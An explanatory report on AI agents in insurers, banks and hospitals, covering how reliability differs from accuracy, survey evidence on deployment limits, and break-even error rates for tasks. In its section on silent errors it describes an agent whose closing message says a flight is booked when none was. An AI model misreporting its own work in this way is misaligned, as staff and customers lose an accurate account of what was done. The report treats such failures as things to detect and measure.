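# Reliability as the limit on deploying AI agents in organisations outside the technology sector

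## What agents do in ordinary organisations, and what it means for one to be reliable

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. In 2025 and 2026 banks, insurers and health-care providers began giving agents some operational work, such as chasing unsettled payments or handling small claims. People disagree about how much more these organisations can hand over. One common view is that agents' best work is already good enough, but that they make mistakes too often and the mistakes are too hard to detect. An example will introduce most of the terms needed to assess this view.

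### Chatbots, rules and agents

A chatbot can tell someone whether home insurance covers spoiled food, but that person then has to act on the answer alone. An agent can also open the policy, look up the weather and fill in the claim. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes agents that talk to customers from traditional chatbots because the agents use tools and take actions during the conversation.

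The model receives a task and a list of tools. It then works in a loop, choosing a next step, calling a tool and reading the result, until it finishes or stops to ask for help. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 conference talks by people who build these systems, describes this cycle of reasoning, action and observation as a foundational pattern.

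Organisations automated clerical work with written rules long before they had AI agents. A rule-based claims system might pay a claim if the policy is active, the sum is under the limit and the postcode had an outage, and otherwise put it in a queue. The system always treats identical inputs the same way, and an engineer can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. But it copes badly with a rambling email or a receipt in an unexpected layout. Organisations want agents because they can usually read both, though an agent may take different actions on the same claim from one day to the next. Many systems combine the two approaches. Su and colleagues found that end-to-end automation often runs on tightly controlled, predefined workflows, while interactive assistants get more freedom.

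### A claim for spoiled food

In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, a system that handles only claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imagined customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. Seven agents share the work. A planner starts the process, and a cyber agent monitors data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy includes food spoilage in severe weather, and the weather agent confirms that there was a matching storm. Then the fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and the payout agent calculates the amount. Finally, the audit agent summarises these decisions for a human claims handler, who decides whether to pay. Allianz says the claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after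 Laura files it.

Emerj's *Artificial intelligence at Allianz* contrasts Nemo with systems that follow predetermined decision trees. The contrast is reasonable for the individual checks, but Allianz's description suggests that their order is fairly fixed.

One agent could do the same job in sequence. The simplest version has five steps: the agent reads the claim, checks it against the policy, values the loss, records the decision in the claims system and pays. (In Nemo, the payment waits for a person.) A step here is one decision or action that can go wrong separately. The agent might read 250 as 2,500, miss an exclusion in the policy, value the food correctly but record the result in another customer's file, or send the money twice.

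Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that processing time for claims under AUD 500 fell from about seven days to less than one. Neither of the two Allianz accounts gives the share of claims that the agents got wrong. According to the second, any claim that the agents would turn down goes to an experienced claims handler. Handing a case to a person instead of completing it is called escalation. Escalating refusals is sensible, because a wrong payment of AUD 250 costs the insurer AUD 250, whereas a wrong refusal harms a customer who may never contest it.

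### Other uses, and where people step in

Finance has some of the better-documented cases. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that agents at BNY, a large New York bank, have logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews, and that their work ranges from payment remediation (sorting out payments that have gone wrong) to code repair. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported that the bank had 134 of them by February 2026, alongside roughly 48,100 human staff, and quoted its head of payment operations, Rachel Lewis, as saying they focus on "very specific repetitive tasks". In an example from PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled, and an agent can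 read the message and pull the records overnight. *The making of a frontier firm*, from Microsoft, one of the bank's suppliers, adds reconciliation (checking that two sets of records agree) and quality assurance to the agents' tasks, and says that human managers direct all of this work.

In health care, agents tend to handle the administrative work around treatment. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that run agents. One team had built an agent that takes over much of the work clinicians do to prepare insurance approval requests and get them approved. Across the interviews, even systems that served outside customers typically supported experts, who made the final check on the agent's output.

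Customer service agents do a wide range of work. Allianz's roadside-assistance business has a voice assistant that answers in several languages and, Allianz says, puts urgent calls first. PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026) reported that the Canadian bank BMO was promoting agents for servicing payment cards in December 2026. The case with the least human involvement is German pet insurance, where Allianz processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 without a person. Software extracts the text of the vet's invoice, AI models compare fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and the system passes doubtful claims to staff. This is closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent, but it shows that an insurer will fully automate simple, frequent claims when staff can handle the doubtful ones.

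### Two agents that are both right 90% of the time

People often confuse three properties of an agent like the one handling Laura's claim. Output quality is how good the work is when the agent succeeds, such as whether the settlement letter is clear or the reasoning in the file is easy to follow. Accuracy is the share of cases the agent gets right. Reliability is stricter, requiring consistently correct behaviour over repeated use under stated conditions, with failures that people can foresee and that do limited harm. Pan and colleagues use a shorter definition, consistent correct behaviour over time. The requirements about failure come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which took them from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

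The phrase "under stated conditions" matters because an agent's record on Australian food claims below AUD 500 doesn't show that it is reliable on travel delay claims, or on food claims for AUD 50,000. The AUD 500 threshold also limits how much one mistaken payment can cost, however reliable the agent is.

Two agents can be equally accurate but differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two agents handle the same 1,000 claims and each gets 90% of them right. The predictable agent always fails on claims with handwritten receipts, a known tenth of the total, and never on anything else. The erratic agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any claim. A test that reported only accuracy would give both the same score, a weakness that Rabanser and colleagues point out in standard evaluations.

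Two other measures can. Suppose that an agent attempts the same task *k* times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed is pass^k. If the agent's chance of success on that task is *p*, and the attempts do not influence one another, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

and the score for a whole set of tasks is the average over the tasks. Anthropic's guide works through an agent with a 75% success rate and three attempts: pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. On the same numbers pass@3 is 98%. The stricter measure, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench*, a test built on simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline.

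The predictable agent has *p* = 1 on nine tenths of the claims and *p* = 0 on the rest, so its pass^5, the score for five attempts, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%. The erratic agent has *p* = 0.9 on every claim, so its pass^5 is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

| Illustration: 1,000 claims | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
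| Expected errors if staff take no claims | 100 | 100 |
| Expected errors if staff take 100 claims | 0 | 90 |

The last row, which assumes that staff make no mistakes, is the one a claims manager would care about. With the predictable agent, the manager sends every handwritten receipt to a person and lets the agent do the other 900 claims, all of which it gets right. No such rule exists for the erratic agent. Whichever 100 claims the staff take, a tenth of the remaining 900 will still be wrong, and staff can find those 90 only by checking all 900.

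Both agents make mistakes at the same rate, despite the gap between 90% and 59%. An insurer normally processes a claim once, and if five *different* claims arrive at random, the chance that all five come out right is about 59% for either agent. The predictable agent's advantage is that someone can learn where its mistakes are, but this helps only if someone does so and if handwritten receipts can be spotted before the work begins. The erratic agent can be improved by running it three times on each claim and taking the majority verdict, which is right 97.2% of the time, provided that the errors are independent and the insurer waits for the vote before paying. Repeated runs don't help the predictable agent, because it would get the handwritten receipts wrong every time.

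Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic's guide notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, so an organisation has to find out how often its agent succeeds at each task.

The agent might help by reporting its own doubts. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it marks as 80% certain are correct. But calibration alone is not enough to decide which claims a person should see. The erratic agent, which is right 90% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every claim as 90% certain, but those marks would not help a manager choose which claims to review. The manager also needs the agent's confidence to be lower on the claims that fail.

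Without such a signal, some mistakes will be silent errors, meaning wrong results that nothing in the workflow flags. Anthropic's guide distinguishes an agent's closing message from the actual outcome. In its example, the message may read "Your flight has been booked" while the airline's database holds no reservation. In Laura's case, the equivalent would be a message saying that AUD 250 is on its way when no payment has been made. She would probably complain within a week or two. If the agent had instead paid her on a policy that lapsed in March, nobody would complain, and the error could recur until someone looked for it.

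### How capable the models are

The models can still do difficult work. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, describes it working for days on ambiguous engineering problems and coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents. The model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer as a person would.

Office processes that cross several applications are harder. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on tasks based on real workflows from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging platform, and the agent has to follow a policy document and write correct data to each. Anthropic's page lists Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%, while Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 31.4%. Agents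 are improving fast but still leave nearly half the tasks undone. We can't tell from a single average how much of that half is due to inability, because a model may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones with each run, as with the two claims agents.

In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. Pass@k is the right measure for a search like this, because the checker rejects failed attempts and one success is enough. Allianz has no comparable way to verify the contents of Laura's freezer, and a payment goes out on the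 first attempt.

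## Finding out whether reliability is the obstacle

An organisation may decide against giving an agent more work for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes. An insurer's policy records may be years out of date, or its claims system may be so old that no outside software can write to it. People who say that reliability holds agents back are claiming that it is the binding constraint, meaning that improving it would allow more deployment.

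This is a stricter test than asking whether errors are a problem. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 food claims a month, but its agent can read the policy records for only 400 of them. The agent handles 95% of those 400 correctly. The errors are a problem, but even a perfect agent would handle only 400 claims, so access to records is the binding constraint. If the insurer then makes the other 600 records readable, the same error rate would produce 50 wrong decisions a month. The manager may not accept that many, and reliability would then become the constraint. Because a firm's answer can change within a year, we should expect surveys of firms at different stages to disagree.

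### What teams with working agents report

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents for the study. The researchers work at three American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Thirteen companies supported the study with gifts. They include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which sell agents or the computing power to run them.

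Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams had a system in full production, and the other six were running pilots. The survey drew 306 responses, and the researchers kept the 86 that described a system in production or pilot. Many of the other respondents had not said what stage their system had reached. Every question was optional, so some of the best-known results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

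One of these is the finding that reliability is the top challenge. The survey asked people to sort five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". Only 29 did so, and 11 of them (38%) put "core technical performance" first. That category covers robustness and reliability, but also scalability, response times and computing resources, so someone mainly worried about a slow voice assistant would also have put it first. Five respondents put compliance and user trust first, and one chose transparency and governance. The remaining 12 (41%) must have chosen data and model integrity or system integration and validation. These categories are mixed too, since the integration category includes testing.

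The ranking is weak evidence that reliability limits deployment. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the true share could lie between about 23% and 56%. A team might also rank reliability first in importance when it already has enough of it.

In the interviews, Pan and colleagues found three recurring problems. Teams lacked test cases for much of the work and had to rely on expert review while they wrote them. Agents made more mistakes as tasks grew more complex, especially when a task combined different types of data. Old systems, with their existing security and compliance rules, limited what teams could let an agent do. This last problem is one of integration, and it came up about as often as the mistakes on complex tasks.

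### What limits on autonomy show

How teams run their agents is better evidence than how they rank their worries. Of the 60 people who said how many steps their agent could take before it needed a person's input, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said four or fewer. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. For example, the agent that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It can vary only how it does each task.

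In the same survey, 80% of respondents said they had built their agent to increase productivity and 72% to reduce the hours people spend on a task. These limits work against both aims, because each stop for a person uses up some of the time saved. A team that was sure the agent would carry on correctly could remove the stop and save more time with no downside, so a team that keeps it presumably thinks the errors would do more harm than the lost time. Giving up autonomy for control is therefore evidence that reliability is limiting how teams use agents.

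But a low step count can have other causes. The task may be short, as Laura's spoiled-food claim was. A rule may require someone's signature. Some teams cap the number of steps to keep response times down, but that can't explain much of the pattern, since 66% of respondents could wait minutes or longer for a result and only about 15% called delay a serious obstacle to deployment.

Two comparisons support the view that reliability is the obstacle. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to their figures, agents ran for more steps before a person stepped in. Teams seem to tighten control when real users arrive, though the two groups contain different systems and nobody followed a single agent from one stage to the next. The second comparison is between the teams interviewed, only one of which let its agent explore freely. That agent moves code to newer versions of the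 software it runs on. It works in a sandbox, a copy cut off from the live system, where each change must pass automatic tests before going further. So the team that gave its agent the most autonomy could check the results with little effort. This is a single case, but it is what we'd expect if reliability were the limiting factor.

But Pan and colleagues also suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, partly because staff know things about the work that the agent doesn't. If they are right, some organisations would keep their checkpoints even with a much better agent, and reliability would not be their constraint.

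The sample limits these findings. The researchers started with teams at large technology companies in their professional network before searching more widely, and they advertised the survey at events for agent builders. Nine of the 17 types of system on their list of interview cases come under software headings, though 44% of the deployed agents in the survey served finance and banking (a system could count in more than one field). Nearly all the respondents who gave a role were technical, and engineers may rank engineering problems higher than compliance officers would.

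More seriously, the study looks only at systems that reached users. Its ranking understates the importance of reliability if firms abandoned other agents because of their mistakes, and overstates it if the reason was lack of access to data. We can't tell from the study which happened more often. The models have also improved a great deal since the interviews, when the teams that named a model were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3.

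### What banks and insurers allow

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a more recent survey, the fourth of its kind. The Bank conducted it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. Neither body sells AI, but firms were describing their controls to their own supervisors and may have wanted to look careful.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures. Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents, and firms could report several levels of autonomy:

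| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

These firms have the budget and staff to install agents, and most have done so, so they plainly don't object to agents in general. But they stop short of letting an agent act without someone watching, and they are most cautious where a mistake would move money or settle a customer's case. Even counting plans for the next year, at most 9% expected to give agents sensitive work like placing trades, sending payments or signing off decisions about customers, compared with 34% for automated messages to customers.

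This is what one would expect if reliability were the constraint, but other things could produce the same pattern. A bank answers to its regulator when it wrongly refuses a customer, so it may want a named person responsible for the decision however good the agent is. Security could also explain it, because an agent that can make payments is worth attacking. When the regulators asked what constrained the use of AI from outside suppliers, 40% of firms named information security and operational resilience (the ability to keep services running through a disruption), and 34% named limited transparency into the supplier's system. The question covered all AI from outside suppliers, not just agents. The concern about transparency is closely related to reliability, though, because a bank that can't see how a system works will struggle to predict when it will fail.

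### The rival explanations

Most organisations are at an earlier stage than these banks. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which covers AI in general, draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses, chosen to represent the country, between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of businesses were using AI, up from 16% a year before, and that 45% of real estate firms were. About two thirds of British businesses were therefore not using AI. An agent's mistakes can't limit a firm that has never tried one, although the technology's reputation for mistakes may put it off trying.

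**Lack of need** is the obvious explanation for those firms, but it may be temporary. Technopolis, a consultancy that carried out the 2025 round of the survey with IFF Research, found that 16% of businesses used AI, 5% planned to start, and 80% did neither. A year later 32% were using it, more than the 21% who had either used it or planned to, so many firms with no plans must have changed their minds. A manager who sees no use for AI now may see one by the next survey.

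**Cost and skills** matter most to small firms. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* describes a survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses in which 21% used AI regularly and 6% had made it part of daily work across the business. Cost, skills and trust held the others back. "Trust" is ambiguous here, because an owner who doesn't trust AI may be worried about wrong answers, leaked data or lost jobs. Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) reports similar financial, technical and workforce barriers for smaller firms. It covers research by the British Chambers of Commerce, which represents businesses and was calling for more government support. But the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed thought the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the pay of the nurses and engineers whose time it saved. Cost can still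 be an obstacle for a firm with six employees, which has few expert hours to save and nobody to set the system up.

**Poor data** is a common answer in surveys by companies that sell data products. *AI initiatives in UK businesses* (Milburn, 2026) describes a survey of 500 senior decision-makers by Snowflake, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data, and the polling company YouGov. Respondents named a shortage of skilled staff, poor data quality and organisational silos among the barriers to wider use. Snowflake gains if firms conclude that they need better data, so its survey deserves some suspicion, but the finding is consistent with the study by Pan and colleagues, in which 12 engineers put data or integration first.

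Firms that have AI often get little from it, possibly because they haven't changed how they work. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI use at their firms and its effects over the past three years. The executives said that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity. Executives who used AI themselves may not have used it much, as the average across the survey was 1.5 hours a week. A firm that gave its staff an AI assistant and changed nothing else would report results like these whatever the assistant's error rate.

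The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports a similar pattern in figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The share of firms with at least ten employees using AI rose from 12% to 35% between 2023 and 2026, but those using it had only 1.6 AI tools on average. Scott Pope of Nexthink, which sells software for monitoring workplace technology, told the outlet that the problem was culture and visibility, not the technology. The ONS figures don't establish that, since a firm might stop at one or two tools because its managers can't think of other uses for AI or because the next tool it tried kept making mistakes.

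**Security and old systems** affect firms that are already trying to connect an agent to their operations. The financial firms ranked security much higher than the engineers did. Pan and colleagues found that teams put the quality and correctness of results ahead of security, even though 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. The difference is probably due to who answered and what their agents were allowed to do. Six of the interviewed teams had given their agents read-only access, which prevents most security disasters and most serious errors. This makes it hard to tell whether security or reliability is the obstacle, because a team with read-only access may fear an attacker, the agent's own mistakes, or both.

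The surveys suggest that reliability is the main obstacle for fewer organisations than supporters of the claim often imply. Small businesses with no AI are held back first by cost and a lack of need or skills. The main obstacles for firms connecting their first agent are often data and old systems. Reliability is the most plausible constraint for organisations that already have agents and are deciding whether to let them act unsupervised, and the best evidence for this is how these organisations behave. None of the surveys includes the decisive test, which would be to give some firms a more reliable agent, change nothing else, and see whether they handed over more work.

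### Why work outside software is more exposed

Reliability could still matter more to an insurer or a hospital than to a software company using the same model, because the insurer finds out about mistakes later. When an agent writes faulty code, the program may fail to compile (turn into something a computer can run) or fail tests that engineers have already written. Both checks take minutes. Pan and colleagues contrast this with their insurance case, where the team learned of the agent's mistakes only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

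The longer a fault goes undetected, the more wrong decisions the organisation has to correct. Suppose an agent decides 200 insurance claims each working day and gets one in a hundred wrong because it misreads a particular exclusion. If a test reveals the fault at the end of the first day, the insurer has two decisions to correct. If a quarterly audit reveals it after 60 working days, the insurer has 120 to correct, even though the agent is equally accurate in both cases, and some of the customers will have spent the money or gone elsewhere. Until the fault is found, the insurer also lacks the information it needs to improve the agent.

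Mistakes in operational work are also harder to undo. A software team can test an agent's changes before releasing them, and can usually restore the old version if the tests miss a mistake. In operational work, a mistaken payment leaves the bank, and a mistaken refusal letter reaches a patient. A wrong ledger entry affects other figures, which someone then has to find and correct.

An organisation also needs people to do the checking. Seventeen of the 20 teams in the interviews had built their agent system themselves, and the team in the insurance case had to spend months collecting and labelling test examples. A regional hospital or a chain of shops seldom has engineers to spare for that. It is more likely to buy an agent from a supplier, which makes the system harder to inspect. DIGIT reports that even among British financial firms, third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems and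 53% of those that firms considered highly material to their business.

The same survey allows a rough test of the argument from verification, because banks write software too. Coding agents and general productivity agents were the most widely deployed types, while customer-facing uses were less common. If cost or general caution were the only obstacles, agents should spread at a similar pace among a bank's programmers and in its complaints department, which share a budget, a regulator and, often, a supplier. The difference is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because suppliers have been selling polished coding agents for longer, and rules about the fair treatment of customers don't apply to a draft of a computer program.

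Exposure to agents' errors also depends on the task, which is a good reason not to treat whole industries as alike. Banks have been checking clerical work for centuries, and reconciliation, which BNY has given to some of its agents, can expose a wrong entry the same day. Software tests miss any fault that nobody thought to test for. A retailer's stock count may be easier to verify than a software company's decision to refuse a refund.

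### Telling a reliability problem from a data or integration problem

A manager can get closer to an answer by examining the organisation's own failures than by reading any of these surveys, and can start by asking two questions about the whole workflow. The first is which checks the organisation would drop if the agent never made another mistake. If it would drop none, because a law or contract requires a person, reliability isn't what limits that step. The second is whether the organisation would let the agent finish the job alone if every record were correct and every system connected. If it still wouldn't, because people don't trust the agent's decisions, reliability probably is the limit.

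Next, someone who knows the work reviews a batch of cases that went wrong. They use a copy of the system that can't pay anyone or write to live records, and ask the following questions about each case.

| Question | Suggests a reliability problem | Suggests another problem |
|---|---|---|
| Could a competent clerk have decided the case correctly from the same information? | Yes | No, because a record was missing or out of date (data) |
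| Does the agent succeed after someone corrects the record by hand? | No, it still makes the mistake | Yes (data) |
| Did the agent choose the right action, only for another system to reject it or time out? | No, it chose the wrong action | Yes (integration) |
| Does the result change when the agent repeats the case with identical information? | Yes | No, but a mistake repeated every time may still be the agent's fault |
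| What changed just before the failures began? | The model or its instructions | A form, a database or a connection |

The last row matters because suppliers often replace their models. One team told Pan and colleagues that a newer model could break a workflow designed around the old one, and the team kept its old models running alongside the new ones. A manager who assumes that an upgrade can only help may spend weeks searching the data for a fault that the new model caused.

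Some cases involve both a data problem and a reliability problem. If a policy record is blank and the agent stops to ask, the organisation has a data problem. If the agent guesses and pays, the organisation also has a reliability problem, because a reliable agent should fail in ways that people can foresee and contain.

Suppose an insurer sorts 50 failed claims and finds 24 with bad records, eight that the claims system rejected and 18 that the agent got wrong despite having everything it needed. A better agent could have completed at most 18 of the 50, so it would make sense for the insurer to start by fixing its records. If the agent had guessed in ten of the 24 cases with bad records, a better agent still could not have completed those claims, but it would have sent them to a person instead of letting a wrong result through.

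A count like this is likely to overstate integration problems and understate reliability problems. When a claims system rejects an update, it usually produces an error message, so the case is counted as a failure. The count misses wrong decisions that go through without an error. The insurer should therefore also have someone decide a random sample of apparently successful claims again from scratch.

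## Setting the error rate a task can bear

How reliable an agent must be depends on the task, because a firm can tolerate more mistakes that cost £20 each than mistakes that cost £5,000. A manager can set a target error rate using the cost of handling a case, the cost of a mistake, and how often staff make mistakes now.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a person handles a case at a cost of c_h and gets a share e_h of cases wrong, while an agent costs c_a and gets a share e_a wrong. L is the cost of an error that nobody catches. The expected cost of each case is then

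- c_h + e_h × L for the person
- c_a + e_a × L for the agent

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use the same kind of sum to choose between language models. They call L the "price of error" and define it as what an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. An agent that works unattended is worth using only if its total is the lower of the two, which means that

e_a < e_h + (c_h − c_a) / L

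The last term is the extra error rate that the saving on handling can pay for. Suppose a person costs £6 a case and gets 1% wrong, while the agent costs £0.50. The saving is £5.50 a case.

| Illustration: cost of an uncaught error | Highest error rate at which the agent is worth using |
|---|---|
| £20 | 28.5% |
| £200 | 3.75% |
| £5,000 | 1.11% |
| £100,000 | 1.01% |

An agent with a 2% error rate would save £3.50 a case on the task where an error costs £200, and lose £44.50 a case on the task where an error costs £5,000. As errors become more expensive, the highest error rate at which the agent still saves money falls towards the staff's own rate of 1%.

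The agent's cost has to include setup and human review as well as the fee for running the model. If the firm spends £60,000 setting the agent up and uses it on 20,000 cases, that adds £3 a case, and the limit on the £200 task falls from 3.75% to 2.25%. Human review adds further cost but catches some of the errors.

Better work doesn't raise an agent's error limit. The formula leaves out the quality of successful work because a correctly paid claim is worth the same to an insurer whether the note on the file is adequate or excellent. If a new model makes fewer mistakes, the agent may come in under the limit, but the limit stays the same. Quality affects the limit only if someone would pay for it. If clearer letters were worth an extra £1 on every claim handled correctly, the limit on the £5,000 task would rise from 1.11% to 1.13%.

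### How often people get it wrong

Managers often guess the human error rate, although it makes up most of the limit when errors are expensive. If staff on the £5,000 task really get 3% of cases wrong instead of 1%, the agent's limit is 3.11%, nearly three times as high.

Data entry has the longest record of measured error rates. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed in the data, 0.29% of fields were wrong. When two people typed the same data and a third settled any differences, the rate was 0.14%. When staff first had to find the information in medical records, it was 6.57%. Organisations want agents to do work that is closer to reading and interpreting a file than to copying a form, so 6.57% is probably the better guide.

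These rates are per field, not per case. At an error rate of 0.29% per field, about 5.6% of 20-field forms would contain at least one mistake if mistakes are independent. Garza and colleagues also warn that different ways of counting can change a rate by a factor of two or more. A manager who compares an agent's errors per claim with a clerk's errors per field will make the agent look far worse than it is.

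Medical coders, who turn a patient's diagnosis into a standard code that hospitals use for payment, make many more mistakes. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues, 2026) sampled 445 discharge records from a Malaysian teaching hospital. A medical officer and a coding expert assigned the main diagnosis again without seeing the original code, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The hospital's four coders had got 76.4% right. An earlier review it cites found a median accuracy of 83.2% across hospitals and a range of 50.5% to 97.8%, so a hospital can't safely assume that another's figure applies to its own coders.

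Many of the coders' errors came from unclear records. The coders were right 81% of the time when the discharge summary stated the diagnosis clearly, and about 40% when it didn't. An agent would work from the same summaries, so it might not do much better on the unclear ones.

*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models at reviewing legal invoices. Nine experienced reviewers decided which of 50 invoices broke a client's billing rules, and their consensus became the answer key. Groups of lawyers and billing staff scored between 68% and 72% on whether to approve or dispute each invoice, at just over $4 an invoice. Models from early 2025 scored between 82% and 92%, at $0.13 or less. An agent that is cheaper and more accurate than staff meets the break-even test whatever an error costs, provided its errors cost no more than theirs.

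The comparison probably favours the models. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software for this kind of work, and some of the invoices were synthetic. The human reviewers also lacked the background on the case and the law firm that they would normally have. When the researchers asked them what they would do in practice, allowing for things like client relationships, their average agreement with the key rose from 72% to 78%, so some of their "errors" were differences of judgement.

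Public bodies sometimes measure their mistakes in money. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to about 24 million people, according to the National Audit Office, and checks a sample of claims for five or six benefits each year. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) puts overpayments due to official error, meaning mistakes or delays by the department and other public bodies, at £1.1 billion. That was 0.4% of spending, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026). Official error also led to £1.2 billion in underpayments. A share of money can't go straight into the formula, because small mistakes on many claims could produce the same 0.4% as large mistakes on a few.

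### Where the average misleads

The break-even formula works with averages, so it is safest when losses are small, frequent and unrelated to one another.

**Rare, very large losses** are easy to miss. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost £100 and one costs £100,000. The average is about £200, so the formula allows an error rate of 3.75%. At that rate, a pilot on 500 cases would produce about 19 errors, with only a 2% chance that they include a £100,000 one. The manager would probably conclude that errors cost £100 each and set the limit at 6.5%. Even at 3.75%, the chance of at least one £100,000 loss over 10,000 cases is about 31%. A large insurer could absorb such a loss, but it might put a small firm out of business.

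Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a good average. Aviation regulators set a separate target for the worst outcomes, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

**Repeated errors** can cause a crisis even when the average error rate is tolerable. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month and each error costs £200. If staff get 1% wrong for unrelated reasons, the insurer loses about £20,000 every month and can budget for it. An agent might instead make no mistakes in most months, but have a 1% chance each month of misreading every claim because somebody has changed a form. It would also average 100 errors a month, but the insurer would lose £2 million in a single month. A badly written staff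 manual could do the same, though with 50 clerks there is a better chance that someone would query it.

**Unusual cases** may have a much higher error rate than the rest. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested language models on choosing the correct holding (the point of law a court decided). Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the general-purpose models, was right 88.2% of the time on the ordinary version of the test. In another version, 1,670 items had no correct holding and the models could decline to answer. Gemini still picked a holding on 37.8% of those items, and the worst model did so on 85.6%. An insurer could face the same problem with claims that match no policy. If its test cases all have a valid policy, the average error rate will be a poor guide to how the agent handles claims without one.

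**Harm to customers** often drops out of L altogether. An organisation that counted only its own losses would record the DWP's £1.2 billion in underpayments as a saving. Zellinger and Thomson's worked example for medical diagnosis has a similar gap. They take $500,000 as the typical malpractice payout, then estimate the chance that a mistaken diagnosis leads to a lawsuit:

- about one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit
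- two thirds of lawsuits involve a real error
- about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong

The chance of a lawsuit after an error is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100, or one in 1,500, and the price of an error is about $333, although the same passage elsewhere gives about $1,000. The $333 may be what an error costs the hospital in court, but a patient whose cancer goes untreated loses far more. A hospital that used $333 would tolerate many more errors than one that counted the patient's loss.

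### Sorting tasks and forbidding some actions

A manager can deal with much of this by sorting the agent's possible actions according to how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. Sorting actions is better than sorting whole jobs, because one claims agent might be able to do everything in this table.

| Illustration | Staff can undo it | Nobody can reliably undo it |
|---|---|---|
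| **Minor harm** | Filing an email under the wrong claim: use the break-even rate | Paying a small claim: use the break-even rate and cap each payment |
| **Severe harm** | Suspending a customer's cover: require an error rate no higher than staff's, and reverse mistakes quickly | Deleting the only copy of a record: forbid it |

Rabanser and colleagues score severity with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high harm. The weights help to compare agents, but they make four minor violations equal to one severe one, and few firms would consider four misfiled emails as bad as a lost database. Rabanser and colleagues themselves treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, whatever the agent's other scores.

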